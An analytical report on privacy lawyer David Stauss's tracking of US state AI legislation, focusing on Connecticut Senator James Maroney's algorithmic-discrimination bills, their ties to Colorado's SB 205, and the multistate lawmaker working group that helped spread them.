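# David Stauss on Connecticut's AI bills and the multistate group of lawmakers behind them

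## David Stauss, his bill tracker and the Connecticut bills

David Stauss is a privacy lawyer in Denver who writes about US state laws on personal data and artificial intelligence. Between early 2024 and July 2025, he followed hundreds of AI bills in his blog and newsletter. They included bills by James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator, to regulate companies that use AI to help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Maroney wanted those companies to guard against discrimination. His first two bills, in 2024 and 2025, passed the Connecticut Senate but went no further, and a third, narrower one became law in May 2026. By then similar bills had appeared in other states, partly because Maroney also chaired a multistate group of lawmakers working on the same problem. Colorado enacted its version in 2024.

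Stauss is a practicing privacy lawyer. He joined Husch Blackwell's Denver office in 2019 to co-lead its privacy team and edited the firm's privacy blog, Byte Back, according to his biography there (Husch Blackwell, *David Stauss*). His work included European data-protection compliance, data-breach emergencies and, earlier, trials for tire makers and an oil refinery. In July 2025 he joined Troutman Pepper Locke as a partner. According to the firm's announcement (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2025), he advises clients on laws such as Colorado's AI Act and defends companies when regulators investigate them.

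So most of the people who pay Stauss are people Maroney's bills would have bound. His opinions are hard to infer from this because his incentives conflict. A client that screens job applicants with AI would like fewer duties, while a lawyer who explains state laws for a living benefits from having many of them. Client work more plausibly shapes what he focuses on. Byte Back's posts carefully explain who falls under a bill, which exemptions apply, who can enforce it and when it takes effect, which is what a company's counsel needs to know first. They contain very little about how often AI systems discriminate or whether the proposed duties would reduce discrimination.

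Stauss has given a few opinions of his own. On his new firm's podcast, in Regulatory Oversight's *AI, Algorithms, and Accountability* (2026), he argued for "thoughtful regulation", meaning rules on specific issues where nearly everyone recognizes the harm, such as teenagers having an AI "friend". He also thought lawmakers could wait too long, as with data brokers, the companies that trade in personal information. They went without much regulation for years, and he expects the rules now arriving to drive many of them out of business. He does not seem to oppose all state AI law, but these remarks are not an endorsement of Maroney's first two bills, which were broad.

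His ties to the lawmakers probably matter more than his ties to clients. Both firms' accounts of his career list the same work on legislation. In 2018 he was the Colorado attorney general's outside expert on a data-breach law. In 2022 and 2023 he sat on the work groups for Connecticut's privacy law and its later amendments on children, as an outside expert for the sponsors. In 2024 he was a member of the multistate AI group that Maroney chaired. On the podcast he called that group a "great forum" and complained that its reputation was worse than it deserved. Byte Back (2024), in a short paragraph of its post on the Colorado bill, reported that the group had met seven times and heard from AI experts, but didn't mention that the blog's editor was a member. Stauss is well placed to report dates, votes and the wording of bills, but he has a stake in how the group's work is judged because he belonged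 to it.

### How the tracker worked

Byte Back had followed state privacy bills since 2020, and in 2024 it applied the same routine to AI. The first post in the series, Byte Back's *AI Legislation Update* (2024), came out on February 14 and sorted bills that would affect private companies into three classes. By the second update, three weeks later, there were too many for that, and Byte Back went to five:

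- algorithmic discrimination bills, the class that held Maroney's;
- bills on automated employment decisions, such as software that ranks job applicants;
- "AI Bill of Rights" bills, which list rights for residents, such as knowing when they are dealing with a machine;
- "working group" bills, which mainly set up a commission to study AI;
- everything else.

Each post covered what had moved since the last one. Readers could also consult a map and, for each class of bill, a chart with links to the bills, their status, last action, hearing dates and sponsors. Davis, Malugade and Stauss (2024) share the byline of the April update, *AI Legislation Update*, so statements from the series are better credited to Byte Back than to Stauss.

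The tracker is most useful as a dated record of where a bill stood, and its totals are less reliable. In February 2024 Byte Back counted 13 states with algorithmic discrimination bills, but the March update moved the entries for Florida, Massachusetts and Utah into the working-group class, which leaves ten. The 13 also included Connecticut, whose bill the public could not yet read because it had only a number and a one-line description. Byte Back acknowledged from the start that the classes were not clearly separated. The figure of 13 is therefore not a reliable measure of how far Maroney's model had spread by early 2024.

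Within a year, the work had become too much for a free blog. Byte Back counted nearly 500 AI bills filed in 2024, and in December it moved its coverage of them to a separate weekly newsletter, Byte Back AI. The first two issues were free, but from January 6, 2025, only paying subscribers could read it. They got news of bills in every active state, hearing summaries, a longer feature and a single chart of all the bills, covering more than 300 in over 40 states by mid-February, according to the issues collected in Byte Back AI's *Fred Sager*, another contributor's archive page.

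This leaves a gap in the public record on Maroney's second bill. Most of the 2025 issues are behind a paywall, and readers without a subscription can see and cite only the short paragraph that introduces each one. In the archive at Byte Back AI's *David Stauss*, the introduction for May 19, 2025, lists a summary of the Connecticut Senate's debate on the bill and a feature on its contents. These would be the best sources from Stauss on the 2025 bill, but only subscribers can read them. The introductions can also mislead. The one for June 9 mentions bills "passing the legislatures in Connecticut and Nevada", but Maroney's AI bill was not one of them.

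The last issue under Stauss's name is dated July 21, 2025, ten days before Troutman Pepper Locke announced his arrival. His old firm's blog now keeps his posts under the heading *David Stauss [Former Attorney]*. One of the last is on SB 1295, a different Maroney bill, which the governor signed on June 25, 2025. Maroney's AI bill failed that year, but SB 1295 amended Connecticut's privacy law, including its rules on profiling (the automated evaluation of people), and Byte Back expected those changes to affect some uses of AI.

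Troutman Pepper Locke also publishes its own free weekly updates on the 2026 session. They are published under the firm's name, so they aren't evidence of Stauss's personal views, but they show how the subject had changed. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026), from April, has ten headings, including chatbots, pricing, health and the most advanced "frontier" models. When Maroney's third bill passed the legislature, the update carried by LexBlog (2026) listed it under chatbots, employment, frontier models and provenance (disclosure about the data behind an AI system), but not under high-risk decisions, the heading closest to the class where his first bill had started.

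### The privacy law that came first

Stauss knew Maroney's methods from an earlier fight over data privacy. He hosted a podcast, Data Privacy Unlocked, on which he interviewed lawmakers who had written state privacy bills, and Maroney appeared twice. The first interview, Data Privacy Unlocked's *Legislating Data Privacy Series, A Conversation with State Senator James Maroney* (2021), deals with S.B. 893, a bill that had just failed and that would have given Connecticut residents rights over the data companies hold on them. Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senate Passes Bill That Incorporates Legislation To Protect Consumer’s Data Privacy* (2021) says the sponsors folded a condensed version into a budget bill, which the Senate passed in a special session that June and sent to the House. The privacy provisions did not become law that year.

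Maroney tried again in 2022, and the Connecticut Data Privacy Act passed, becoming the fifth broad consumer privacy law in the country. In the second interview, as Byte Back summarized it, he explained what had changed after "coming up just short". He had set up a work group that brought the interested parties together between sessions, when there was time to argue over wording, and had then dealt with a run of last-minute problems before the vote. Stauss, who interviewed him, had also worked on the law. According to his biography, he took part in the work groups for it and its amendments in 2022 and 2023.

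Maroney then tried the same method on AI. Puffer (2023) reported in *'Eyes Wide Open'*, for the Hartford Business Journal, that by November 2023 Connecticut already had safeguards against AI discrimination in state services, and a legislative working group was drafting rules for private business ahead of the next session. At the same time, Maroney led a separate multistate group of lawmakers from nearly thirty states.

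On the 2026 podcast, Stauss said that AI legislation was following the same pattern as privacy legislation. Congress did nothing, a few state lawmakers stepped in, and many of those who had written privacy laws moved on to AI. This describes well who was involved and how they worked, but it would have been a less reliable guide to how the AI bill would fare. The privacy bill needed one more year and a work group to pass. The AI bill had a work group from the beginning but still failed twice, and it passed only after losing its central rules on discrimination.

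### How a Connecticut bill moves, and what the terms mean

Connecticut's legislature, the General Assembly, has a Senate and a House of Representatives. A bill begins in a committee with members from both chambers. Maroney's AI bills went to the General Law Committee, which he chairs on the Senate side. "SB" stands for Senate Bill, and because the numbering restarts, the 2024 and 2025 bills are both called SB 2.

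The first Connecticut bill shows the usual path. The committee took it up on February 7, 2024, when it had only a number and a description, and the text followed two weeks later. The public hearing was on February 29. By mid-March the committee had voted in favor. The bill then went to the legislature's research and budget offices, and Byte Back expected two more committees to handle it before the full Senate could vote. The Senate passed an amended version on April 24, leaving two weeks before the session closed on May 8.

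A bill has to pass both chambers before the legislative session's closing date, and then the governor can sign or veto it. If the House has not voted by the last day, the bill fails and its sponsor has to start again the next year. This means a bill can fail without a public vote. If the governor threatens a veto, for example, House leaders can choose not to call one. There is less time in even-numbered years, such as 2024 and 2026, because the session is shorter.

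Suppose a landlord buys software that scores people who apply for an apartment. Under the bills, the company that built the software is the developer (the term also covers a company that substantially modifies someone else's system), and the landlord is the deployer. Whether to rent to someone is a consequential decision, meaning one that seriously affects a person's access to something important. Colorado's act, which Byte Back described as largely tracking the Connecticut bill of the time, lists education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. The software is a high-risk system if it makes such a decision or is a "substantial factor" in making it, so a program that only stores the application forms would not count.

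The duties in these bills are meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines this as use of an AI system that results in "any unlawful differential treatment or impact" disfavoring people because of a legally protected classification, such as race or disability. Differential treatment means handling people differently because of their group. Differential impact is wider. The landlord's software might never look at ethnicity and still turn down one ethnic group far more often, because it relies on something that goes along with ethnicity. The word "unlawful" ties both to discrimination law. Byte Back's updates used a shorter working definition, "differential treatment" based on protected class, which leaves out both impact and unlawfulness. That is good enough for sorting bills, but finding out what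 a bill covers requires reading its text.

The 2024 bills required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to guard against algorithmic discrimination. That standard is vague, so the drafters added a rebuttable presumption, a term from the law of evidence. If the landlord has done the things on the bill's list, such as assessing the software's risks and notifying applicants, the law presumes that the landlord took reasonable care. The state then has the burden of proving otherwise.

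### The three bills in brief

SB 2 (2024) passed the Senate 24 to 12 on April 24, 2024 (Connecticut Senate Democrats, *Senator Maroney Leads Advancement of Landmark Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2024). It died without a House vote on May 8, the same day Colorado's legislature passed SB 205. SB 2 (2025) passed the Senate in mid-May 2025 and also never came up in the House. Governor Ned Lamont had threatened a veto in both years. SB 5 (2026) passed the Senate on April 21 and the House on May 1 (Freshfields, *Connecticut Poised to Enact One of the Nation's Most Comprehensive AI Laws*, 2026), and Lamont signed it on May 27. It has separate rules for companion chatbots, hiring software and frontier models. *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026) notes that it does not address algorithmic discrimination. Colorado rewrote SB 205 the same year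 through SB 189.

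## What the bills required and how closely they match

SB 2 (2024) changed repeatedly during its three months in the legislature, so its requirements depend on the version. The Connecticut General Assembly had a full text by February 21 and a committee text by April 2, followed by a series of Senate amendments. The most important version is the one the Senate passed on April 24. Rice (2024) summarized it in *Connecticut Senate Bill 2 Two-Pager Cheat Sheet* for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that also facilitated Maroney's multistate group. The summary therefore comes from a sympathetic source, but the earlier texts match it on most of the duties.

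### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a Connecticut employer with 200 staff buys a system that scores résumés, and its recruiter interviews only the people with the highest scores and rejects an applicant with a low one. The vendor is the developer and the employer is the deployer. Hiring is a consequential decision, and the bill covers the system even though a recruiter is involved. In Rice's summary, an AI output is a "substantial factor" if it assists in making the decision and can alter the outcome. The score meets both conditions because it determines who gets an interview.

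The vendor has to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. It also has to give the employer documents on the system's purpose, training data, performance and possible biases, and on what the vendor did about those biases. The Connecticut General Assembly's committee text added that the vendor should, as far as feasible, hand over whatever the employer needs for its own assessment, though the vendor could withhold trade secrets. The vendor also has to publish a summary of the high-risk systems it sells and how it manages the risk of discrimination.

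The employer has the same duty of care and more paperwork. It needs a risk management policy that sets out which people and processes will find and reduce discrimination. It also needs an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, performance, risk of discrimination and the steps taken to reduce that risk. It must redo the assessment every year and after any substantial modification, and keep it for at least three years. Much of this depends on the vendor's documents, since a recruiter has no other way of knowing what kind of résumés the system was trained on, and that is a good practical reason for regulating both companies.

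The applicant should learn before the decision that a high-risk system will play a part in it, and what the system is for. If Connecticut's privacy law covers the employer, the notice must also explain the right to opt out of profiling that leads to solely automated decisions. CBIA's *Senate Approves Sweeping AI Legislation* (2024), from a Connecticut business association that strongly objected to the bill, describes a similar hiring case. After the rejection, the employer must give the principal reason for it, how far the AI contributed, what data it processed and where the data came from. The applicant can correct wrong personal data and appeal, with review by a human "if technically feasible", which it nearly always would be for a single résumé.

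None of this entitles the applicant to the job, or to sue under the bill. What the applicant gains is mostly information.

### What happens if the system proves biased

If the employer found that the system rejected applicants over 50 far more often than equally qualified younger ones, the committee text gave it ninety days to tell the state. A vendor that learned of the problem had ninety days to tell the state and every other customer it knew of. An amendment on April 17 narrowed the duty to report. According to CBIA's *Senate Refers Amended AI Bill to Judiciary Committee* (2024), companies would have to report only discrimination they discovered had happened, and no longer discrimination that was merely likely.

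The attorney general could then bring a case, but proof of bias would not be enough to win, because the bill required reasonable care and a careful company can still end up with a biased system. If the rebuttable presumption applied, the state would have to show that the employer had still failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by ignoring a warning in the vendor's documents.

The employer would also have had an affirmative defense if it could prove that it found the violation through its own testing, fixed it, and otherwise followed a recognized framework for managing AI risk, such as the one from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. Companies would also have had a right to 60 days to fix an alleged violation, but that right would have lasted only five months, from February 1, 2026, when the bill was to take effect, until June 30, 2026.

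The Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities, Connecticut's civil rights agency, could still pursue the employer under existing discrimination statutes, where the presumption would not help the employer. Future of Privacy Forum's *Setting the Stage* adds that the attorney general could not bring a claim that the commission was already bringing over the same conduct. So an applicant who wanted a remedy would probably have turned to the existing statutes, using the explanation that the new law required.

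The February text let only the attorney general enforce the bill. The committee's version also gave powers to the Commissioner of Consumer Protection and the civil rights commission. Individuals could have taken complaints to the civil rights commission. CBIA called this "a back-door private right of action", meaning a way for private people to bring cases themselves. The April 17 amendment removed that option, and the version the Senate passed again left enforcement to the attorney general alone.

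CBIA and Rice disagreed about how much of this would have applied to small employers. CBIA read the exception as freeing deployers with fewer than 50 full-time staff from enforcement and from all the reporting and notice duties, provided they did not train the system on their own data. It argued that the exception was nearly useless, because hiring software needs tuning with an employer's data and the bill did not define "training". Rice thought small deployers could skip the risk management policy and the impact assessment, but kept the duty of care and still had to notify applicants. Rice's reading is more likely right, since Colorado's closely related act also excuses small businesses from only some of the duties. CBIA's complaint about "training" is reasonable under either reading.

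### How far Colorado followed Connecticut

Robert Rodriguez, the Colorado Senate's majority leader, filed SB 205 on April 10, 2024, after coordinating the drafting with Maroney. Byte Back described the bill as largely tracking Connecticut's, and the texts support that description. Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), as filed, lists the same twelve protected traits as Connecticut's committee text, including less common ones such as reproductive health and limited proficiency in English. It makes the same exceptions for companies that test their own systems for bias, for efforts to widen a pool of applicants, and for private clubs. The duties also appear in the same order, with the same ninety-day deadlines and starting date of July 1, 2025.

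Byte Back named only one difference between the Colorado and Connecticut bills, which was that Colorado's attorney general could write rules. Under the Colorado act as passed, a company was presumed to have used reasonable care if it followed the statute and any further requirements in those rules. The attorney general could therefore add to what the presumption required, while Connecticut's requirements would have stayed fixed until the legislature changed them.

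Byte Back also reported two cuts that Colorado made between filing and passage. Lawmakers removed the section on general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and go into many products. They also took "a criminal justice remedy" and "an essential good or service" off the list of consequential decisions. Connecticut also cut its bill, which was the model for Colorado's. BSA, a software trade group, urged Colorado to strike the general-purpose section and align with the Connecticut version of April 23, which suggests that Connecticut had already dropped its own section. Connecticut had removed essential goods and services from its list by the time its Senate voted. The two bills ended up differing only on the criminal justice category, because Connecticut's Senate kept sentencing, parole and similar decisions.

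Byte Back described the structure of SB 205 as an attempt to balance innovation against consumer protection, which it called a "stated goal" of the group and the drafters. It pointed to three features. The duty of care comes with the presumption and the affirmative defense, which give companies a reason to look for problems early. Only the attorney general can enforce the act. The general-purpose section was removed, which narrowed the bill and addressed complaints made during the drafting and at the Senate committee's hearing. The post concluded that it "remains to be seen" whether the balance was right.

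This is a fair account of what the drafters were trying to do, but it mostly accepts their description of the problem. The bills' effect would depend largely on how companies responded to the presumption. An employer that takes the impact assessment seriously may find the bias against older applicants before it rejects many of them, but one that just fills in the form and files it gets much the same legal protection, at least until the state can show it was careless. We can't tell from the texts which kind of employer would be more common.

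Byte Back noted that advocates had attacked SB 205 both for going too far and for not going far enough, but it did not name them or give their arguments. CBIA argued that Connecticut's bill went too far. It expected small firms to struggle with the terms, and warned that AI start-ups would avoid the state if its neighbors had no such rules. Business groups wanted the law to wait until enough nearby states had adopted something similar. Those who think the bills do not go far enough could object that a rejected applicant cannot sue under either one and must rely on the attorney general to act.

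### Small changes in the definitions

The two central definitions shifted from draft to draft. Apart from the words in quotation marks, the table paraphrases them.

| Text | Algorithmic discrimination | High-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| SB 2 (2024), February 21 | An automated decision tool "materially increases the risk" of "unjustified" differential treatment or impact | Makes a consequential decision when deployed, or is a "controlling factor" in it |
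| SB 2 (2024), committee text | The same, but for any AI system | Built and marketed, or deliberately modified, to make the decision or be a "controlling factor" in it |
| SB 205, as introduced | An AI system "materially increases the risk" of "unlawful" differential treatment or impact | Built and marketed, or deliberately modified, to make the decision or be a "substantial factor" in it |
| SB 205, as enacted | Use of an AI system "results in" "unlawful" differential treatment or impact | Makes the decision when deployed, or is a "substantial factor" in it |
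| SB 2 (2025), as introduced | Use of an AI system "results in" "unlawful" differential treatment or impact | Makes the decision when deployed, or is a "substantial factor" in it |

The version of SB 2 that Connecticut's Senate passed in 2024 defined a high-risk system in the same way as Colorado's enacted law.

Both changes favor companies such as the employer with the résumé system. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's February text, a system could be discriminatory for raising the risk of unfair treatment, even if nobody had yet lost a job over it. The phrase "results in" now requires an actual effect. Replacing "unjustified" with "unlawful" lets an employer look up what discrimination law forbids, whereas "unjustified" would have left courts to decide what counts as a good enough reason.

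The definition of a high-risk system moved the other way. If a recruiter pastes résumés into a general chatbot and asks for a ranking, the chatbot probably would not be high-risk under the committee text, because nobody built or marketed it for hiring. Under Colorado's enacted wording, it would be high-risk if the ranking is a substantial factor in who gets the job, because what counts is how the employer uses it. Colorado's act exempts systems that answer questions and make recommendations in ordinary language under a policy against harmful content, but not when the system is a substantial factor in a consequential decision.

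The bills also changed how much an AI's output must influence a decision. SB 205 as introduced defined a substantial factor as a "key factor" in a human's decision. The enacted version covers more systems because the output only has to help make the decision and be capable of altering the result. The Connecticut General Assembly's SB 2 (2025) narrowed this by requiring the output to actually alter the outcome. It also excluded any output where a person took part in the data processing behind it, considered the data meaningfully and had the power to change the result. An employer could try to avoid the law by adding a recruiter to that process, and the dispute would then be over what "meaningfully" means.

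*The Return of Connecticut’s SB 2* (2025), by MultiState, a firm that tracks state bills, also judged this definition narrower than Colorado's. It contrasted the 2025 bill with a "controlling factor" standard in 2024, but while the early 2024 drafts used that standard, the text the Senate passed did not. MultiState also noted that the 2025 bill required notice to the attorney general only if the discrimination affected at least 1,000 consumers, and let a rejected applicant appeal only if the decision rested on inaccurate data. In the résumé example, an applicant with an accurate résumé and a biased score would have had no right of appeal, though this is the person such a bill is most plainly meant to help.

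The 2025 bill added a third kind of company, the integrator, which builds someone else's high-risk system into its own product without substantially changing it. A recruitment website that adds another firm's scoring tool would be an integrator. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 2* (2025) lists the same duty of reasonable care for integrators as for developers and deployers. According to MultiState, the role first appeared in the original version of Virginia's HB 2094, but lawmakers there later removed it. Maroney said he wanted to stay as close as possible to Colorado's act, so his second bill drew on at least two other states, Colorado and Virginia.

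There are also signs that Texas's first draft, HB 1709, was related to Colorado's act. In January 2025 Byte Back AI (2025) compared ten key definitions in Colorado's act with those in HB 1709, the proposed Texas Responsible AI Governance Act. Both bills defined these terms, which suggests that they dealt with similar questions, but this is much weaker evidence of copying than the matching clauses in Colorado and Connecticut. The comparison is available only to subscribers.

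### What shared wording can prove

In *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025) used computers to check bills for copying. Their study, a joint project of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University, compares 1,804 state and federal bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025 with three model bills, which are templates that outside groups write for lawmakers to adapt. One came from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and another from the American Legislative Exchange Council. The third, which the news outlet Recorded Future News had obtained, reportedly came from Workday, a large seller of human resources software.

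The researchers split each text into sentences and kept those of at least ten words. They scored pairs of sentences by how many insertions and deletions it takes to turn one into the other. They called a bill "highly similar" to a model if at least ten of the model's sentences scored 80% or more against it.

Nine bills met that test for the Workday model: three from 2023, five from 2024 and one from early 2025. They came from Illinois, California, New York, Washington, Oklahoma and Rhode Island. Recorded Future News had earlier reported similarities to the Workday text in six state bills, including SB 2. Pham and colleagues mostly confirmed that reporting, but SB 2 fell below their threshold. They also added a bill the reporters had not listed, Oklahoma's HB 3835.

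This counts against the idea that Maroney's bill was a copy of Workday's, but it does not rule out borrowing, because a bill with nine matching sentences fails the test just as one with none does. The researchers used only the latest version of each bill, so they did not test the February text of SB 2, which still used the term "automated decision tool". They also trimmed bills of more than 5,000 words to the parts around certain keywords, almost certainly including SB 2, which ran to 58 pages in committee.

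In March 2024, Byte Back's tracker listed bills from all six of those states, including Oklahoma's HB 3835, in the same algorithmic discrimination class as SB 2. This result shows that the class contained at least two families of text, so a bill in it could be based more on Workday's text than on Maroney's.

Pham and colleagues did not compare Connecticut's SB 2 with Colorado's SB 205. Reading the two bills' drafts in date order gives better evidence, and shows that some wording appeared first in Connecticut and some first in Colorado. Connecticut's committee text and Colorado's first version both defined a consequential decision by its effect on a consumer's "access to" a job or a home. On April 17 Connecticut changed this to "provision or denial", and Colorado's final act has the new phrase. "Substantial factor" was in Colorado's bill on April 10, when Connecticut's published text still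 had "controlling factor". Connecticut's Senate adopted "substantial factor" two weeks later.

Even this order of events is uncertain evidence of who wrote what. Byte Back reported that Maroney's bill went through several rounds of revised drafts, and Rodriguez was coordinating with Maroney, so a phrase that first became public in Colorado could have come from an unpublished Connecticut draft. Matching text could also come from a trade group that asks one state to adopt the other's latest wording, as BSA did in its letter, even if neither senator proposed it. Long passages of matching text are strong evidence that two bills have a common source, but identifying that source takes testimony or the drafts themselves. A lack of matching text doesn't rule out borrowing, because a lawmaker can adopt another bill's whole scheme of duties and presumptions and rewrite every sentence.

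## How the multistate group spread the bills

Byte Back's May 2024 post on Colorado's bill gives the most detailed account of the drafts. According to the post, the group began meeting in the summer of 2023 to educate lawmakers interested in AI and coordinate the states' approaches so that their laws could work together. Maroney and Rodriguez worked on their drafts after those meetings, and interested parties received an initial draft before either state's legislative session opened.

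On this account, the group did the teaching and two of its members did the drafting.

On March 7, before filing the Colorado bill, Rodriguez told a panel held by Stauss's firm, Husch Blackwell, that the bill he was drafting would track "portions" of Connecticut's (Byte Back, 2024). The finished bill followed Connecticut's more closely than that word suggests. Rodriguez may have been cautious in March, or he may have borrowed more as the deadline approached. His statement is better evidence of borrowing than any comparison of the two texts.

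Byte Back names only the two senators as drafters, while Bloomberg Law's *Connecticut Lawmaker Gains Prominence as States Grapple With AI* (2024) says dozens of legislators helped create Maroney's bill. That is compatible with Stauss's account if the help was mostly discussion and expert briefings.

### Who belonged and how it worked

Maroney said he got the idea for the group while writing Connecticut's privacy bill and talking to Rodriguez, who was writing Colorado's. He was speaking at a late 2023 conference covered in *What's next for US state-level AI legislation* (2023), from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The two lawmakers compared how bills got passed as well as what was in them. Maroney said legislators get stuck in their "own state silo", and he wanted to check what he was hearing against what colleagues elsewhere had heard. Many members had no background in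 technology, so the group looked for laws that had already worked somewhere. Maroney suggested Connecticut's own law and a New York bill on deepfakes as possible templates.

Sources disagree about when the group began. In their open letter, the members say they had worked together since 2022, which probably counts the privacy talks. Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers* says Maroney described his plan in May 2023 and that more than 60 lawmakers started meeting that September. IAPP reported that the group met every two weeks. At that rate, it would have held its seventh meeting by early December, in time for the two senators to circulate a draft before their sessions, so Stauss's order of events is plausible.

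The group then grew quickly. In October 2024, the Future of Privacy Forum (2024) announced that the group had over 200 lawmakers from more than 45 states. A month later, Communications Daily's *Several States Preparing Comprehensive AI Bills for 2025* (2024) reported that lawmakers from 47 states had taken part, all except Indiana, Alabama and North Dakota. Joining showed interest in the subject but didn't commit anyone to a bill.

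The Future of Privacy Forum's *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group* sets out the group's rules. Any state legislator, public official or current member of their staff could join. A steering committee chose the topics and speakers, and the Forum helped find the speakers. Maroney chaired the committee, whose other members were six Democratic legislators, three Republicans and an official from California's privacy agency. The group alternated between open sessions, where outside experts spoke, and closed sessions for lawmakers and staff.

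Those membership rules leave Stauss's position unclear. His biographies call him a member in 2024, but he was a private lawyer, not a public official. He may have attended as an outside expert, or the earlier, smaller group may have been less strict. He probably did not sit in on the closed sessions, at least under the later rules, so his first-hand knowledge of them was probably limited.

All sessions ran under the Chatham House Rule, which usually lets people repeat what they heard without saying who said it. The Forum's version also barred participants from sharing the details of conversations, even with other Forum staff. This may have helped Republicans and Democrats speak freely. But outsiders have almost no record of what members asked each other for, and have to rely on interviews and the bills that members later filed.

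Several lawmakers in the group also served on the National Conference of State Legislatures' task force on AI, where Maroney was vice chair. Two members with similar bills could have picked up the idea there rather than in the group.

### Was there a model bill?

The Forum's page says the group did not aim to advance specific policies or proposals, though individual members might release model legislation on their own. But Maroney told Communications Daily in November 2024 that the goal was a basic framework that other states could replicate. In the same article, Tatiana Rice, who worked on state legislation at the Forum, spoke only of reaching a "common understanding". In December, citing an interview with Maroney, Pluribus News' *Conn. Senate Dems make AI bill a 2025 priority* (2024) reported that the group itself would unveil a model bill early in 2025.

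The open letter, which IAPP published on December 12, 2024, had 62 signatories from 32 states. They wrote that "we" planned to release draft models by the beginning of January and gather feedback on them, but added that a model written by some members would not imply endorsement by the rest. All the legislators on the steering committee signed except Florida's Fiona McFarland, a Republican.

Signing the letter committed a lawmaker to much less than supporting Maroney's bill did. The signatories agreed that AI policy should rest on strong privacy laws, that people should know when AI is making a consequential decision about them, and that important systems need human oversight. The letter lists Colorado's act among recent examples, but its shared beliefs do not include a duty to take reasonable care against discrimination. A Republican who signed could have voted against SB 2 (2025) without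 contradicting the letter.

The working group heard public feedback on the promised drafts on January 27, 2025, in two live-streamed sessions. Future of Privacy Forum's *Public Feedback Sessions for Multi-State AI Policy Working Group* lists two texts for discussion, a "High-Risk AI" framework based on Maroney's and Rodriguez's legislation and the Texas bill by Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican on the steering committee. Fifteen speakers had five minutes each, followed by questions from lawmakers. The speakers included representatives of Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Workday, the AFL-CIO union federation and several consumer groups.

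The speakers' own records show that the framework and Connecticut's bill were separate documents. In *Testimony of Bethany Abbate*, Abbate (2025) commented on "the model legislation and the CT variation" for a software trade association, then discussed what the Connecticut bill added, such as rules on technical documentation and on labeling AI-made content. Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Testifies on State AI Legislation Model to Multistate Group of Lawmakers* (2025) lists three texts: a Texas bill, a Connecticut bill and a framework for lawmakers in other states to use.

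A model bill existed by January 2025, and the group's chairman presented it at a group event. Maroney and Rodriguez appear to have supplied its contents, and nothing in these accounts shows the wider membership drafting it or voting on it. The Forum's description is defensible if read narrowly, but few readers would have guessed from it that the chairman was about to present a model for other states. The model also came too late to explain the first bills, SB 2 (2024) and SB 205, which were its source material.

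The hearing also showed how hard it would be to keep the states' versions alike. Abbate wanted narrower definitions of "algorithmic discrimination" and "substantial factor", and complained that some bills had added the company categories "distributor" and "integrator". The Consumer Federation worried about overbroad exemptions and wanted people to be able to sue. EPIC (2025), a privacy advocacy group, also asked for a right to sue and for broad definitions without loopholes. A sponsor who made concessions to either side in their own state would move away from the shared text.

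In December 2024, Stauss reported in Byte Back AI (2024) that three members of the group were "moving forward with AI bills": Maroney in Connecticut, Capriglione in Texas and Michelle Maldonado in Virginia. He was careful not to call these the group's bills. Maldonado's HB 747 was carrying over from the 2024 session, so it predated the January framework, and Capriglione had already circulated his own draft, which Pluribus News said could become a model for Republican states.

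MultiState's *The New Wave of Comprehensive Consumer Protection AI Bills* (2025) gave the group a larger role. It reported that members had reached a consensus on their video calls, based on the core of the Connecticut and Colorado bills, and planned to introduce versions in at least a dozen states. By mid-January, MultiState had found 11 such bills in seven states, and each of those states had at least one signatory to the open letter. This overlap fits MultiState's account, but some of it would have appeared without any coordination, because a lawmaker who cares about AI is more likely both to sign the letter and to sponsor a bill.

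### The case against the group

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, thought the pattern suggested that the group was more than a place to learn. Ball (2025), in *The Coming Year of AI Regulation in the States*, pointed out that the sponsors in Connecticut, Colorado, Virginia and Texas all sat on its steering committee. In February 2025 he also argued in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that the bills brought major parts of the European Union's AI Act into American states and that the Forum helped bring them there.

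His best evidence is the wording of Virginia's 2025 bill. The AI Act exempts a system from its high-risk rules if, among other things, it performs "a narrow procedural task" or improves the result of work a human has already completed. Virginia's bill has the same exemptions in the same order and in nearly the same words. Its required impact assessments also resemble the European ones. Someone who worked on the Virginia text, or on a text behind it, almost certainly consulted the AI Act.

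The case against the Forum is weaker. Ball relies on its presence in Europe, its staff's favorable articles about the bills, public thanks from legislators, and the steering committee's record. He wrote that nearly every legislator on the committee had introduced such a bill. His own list of pending bills, with Colorado's law added, covers five of the nine states those legislators came from. MultiState had found one more in New York and had heard that another was coming in Florida. Counting those comes closer to "nearly every" but still leaves out Alaska and Minnesota. Ball also concedes that nobody can say who led the effort. And he complains that the bills add liability for negligence just as the EU was backing away from its own attempt to impose liability on AI, so they are not simply European law.

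Ball's objection on cost would apply whoever wrote the bills. As a rough guide to what the state bills would cost, he used a European think tank's estimate that the AI Act would typically add 5 to 15 percent to companies' AI spending, and as much as 17 percent. The estimate predates ChatGPT, and Ball expects general-purpose chatbots to push the cost up, because a chatbot might have thousands of uses to assess while a bank's loan model has one. This is a real difficulty for bills that require an assessment of each high-risk use. But the figures are for a different law, and he doesn't estimate the cost of any state bill. One of his examples, a plumber who might need an impact assessment before using a chatbot to draft invoices, doesn't fit Colorado's act, because plumbing is not on its list of covered services.

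He also doubts that the harm justifies the expense. He cites a Washington Post survey of police departments that found eight false arrests caused by faulty facial recognition, and argues that existing civil rights and consumer law can deal with discrimination when it comes to light. The arrests are a poor test of bills that are mainly about jobs, loans and housing. His point about existing law is stronger, but it works only if someone notices the discrimination. A rejected applicant who never learns that software scored the application has little reason to complain, and the notices in Maroney's bills were meant to fix that.

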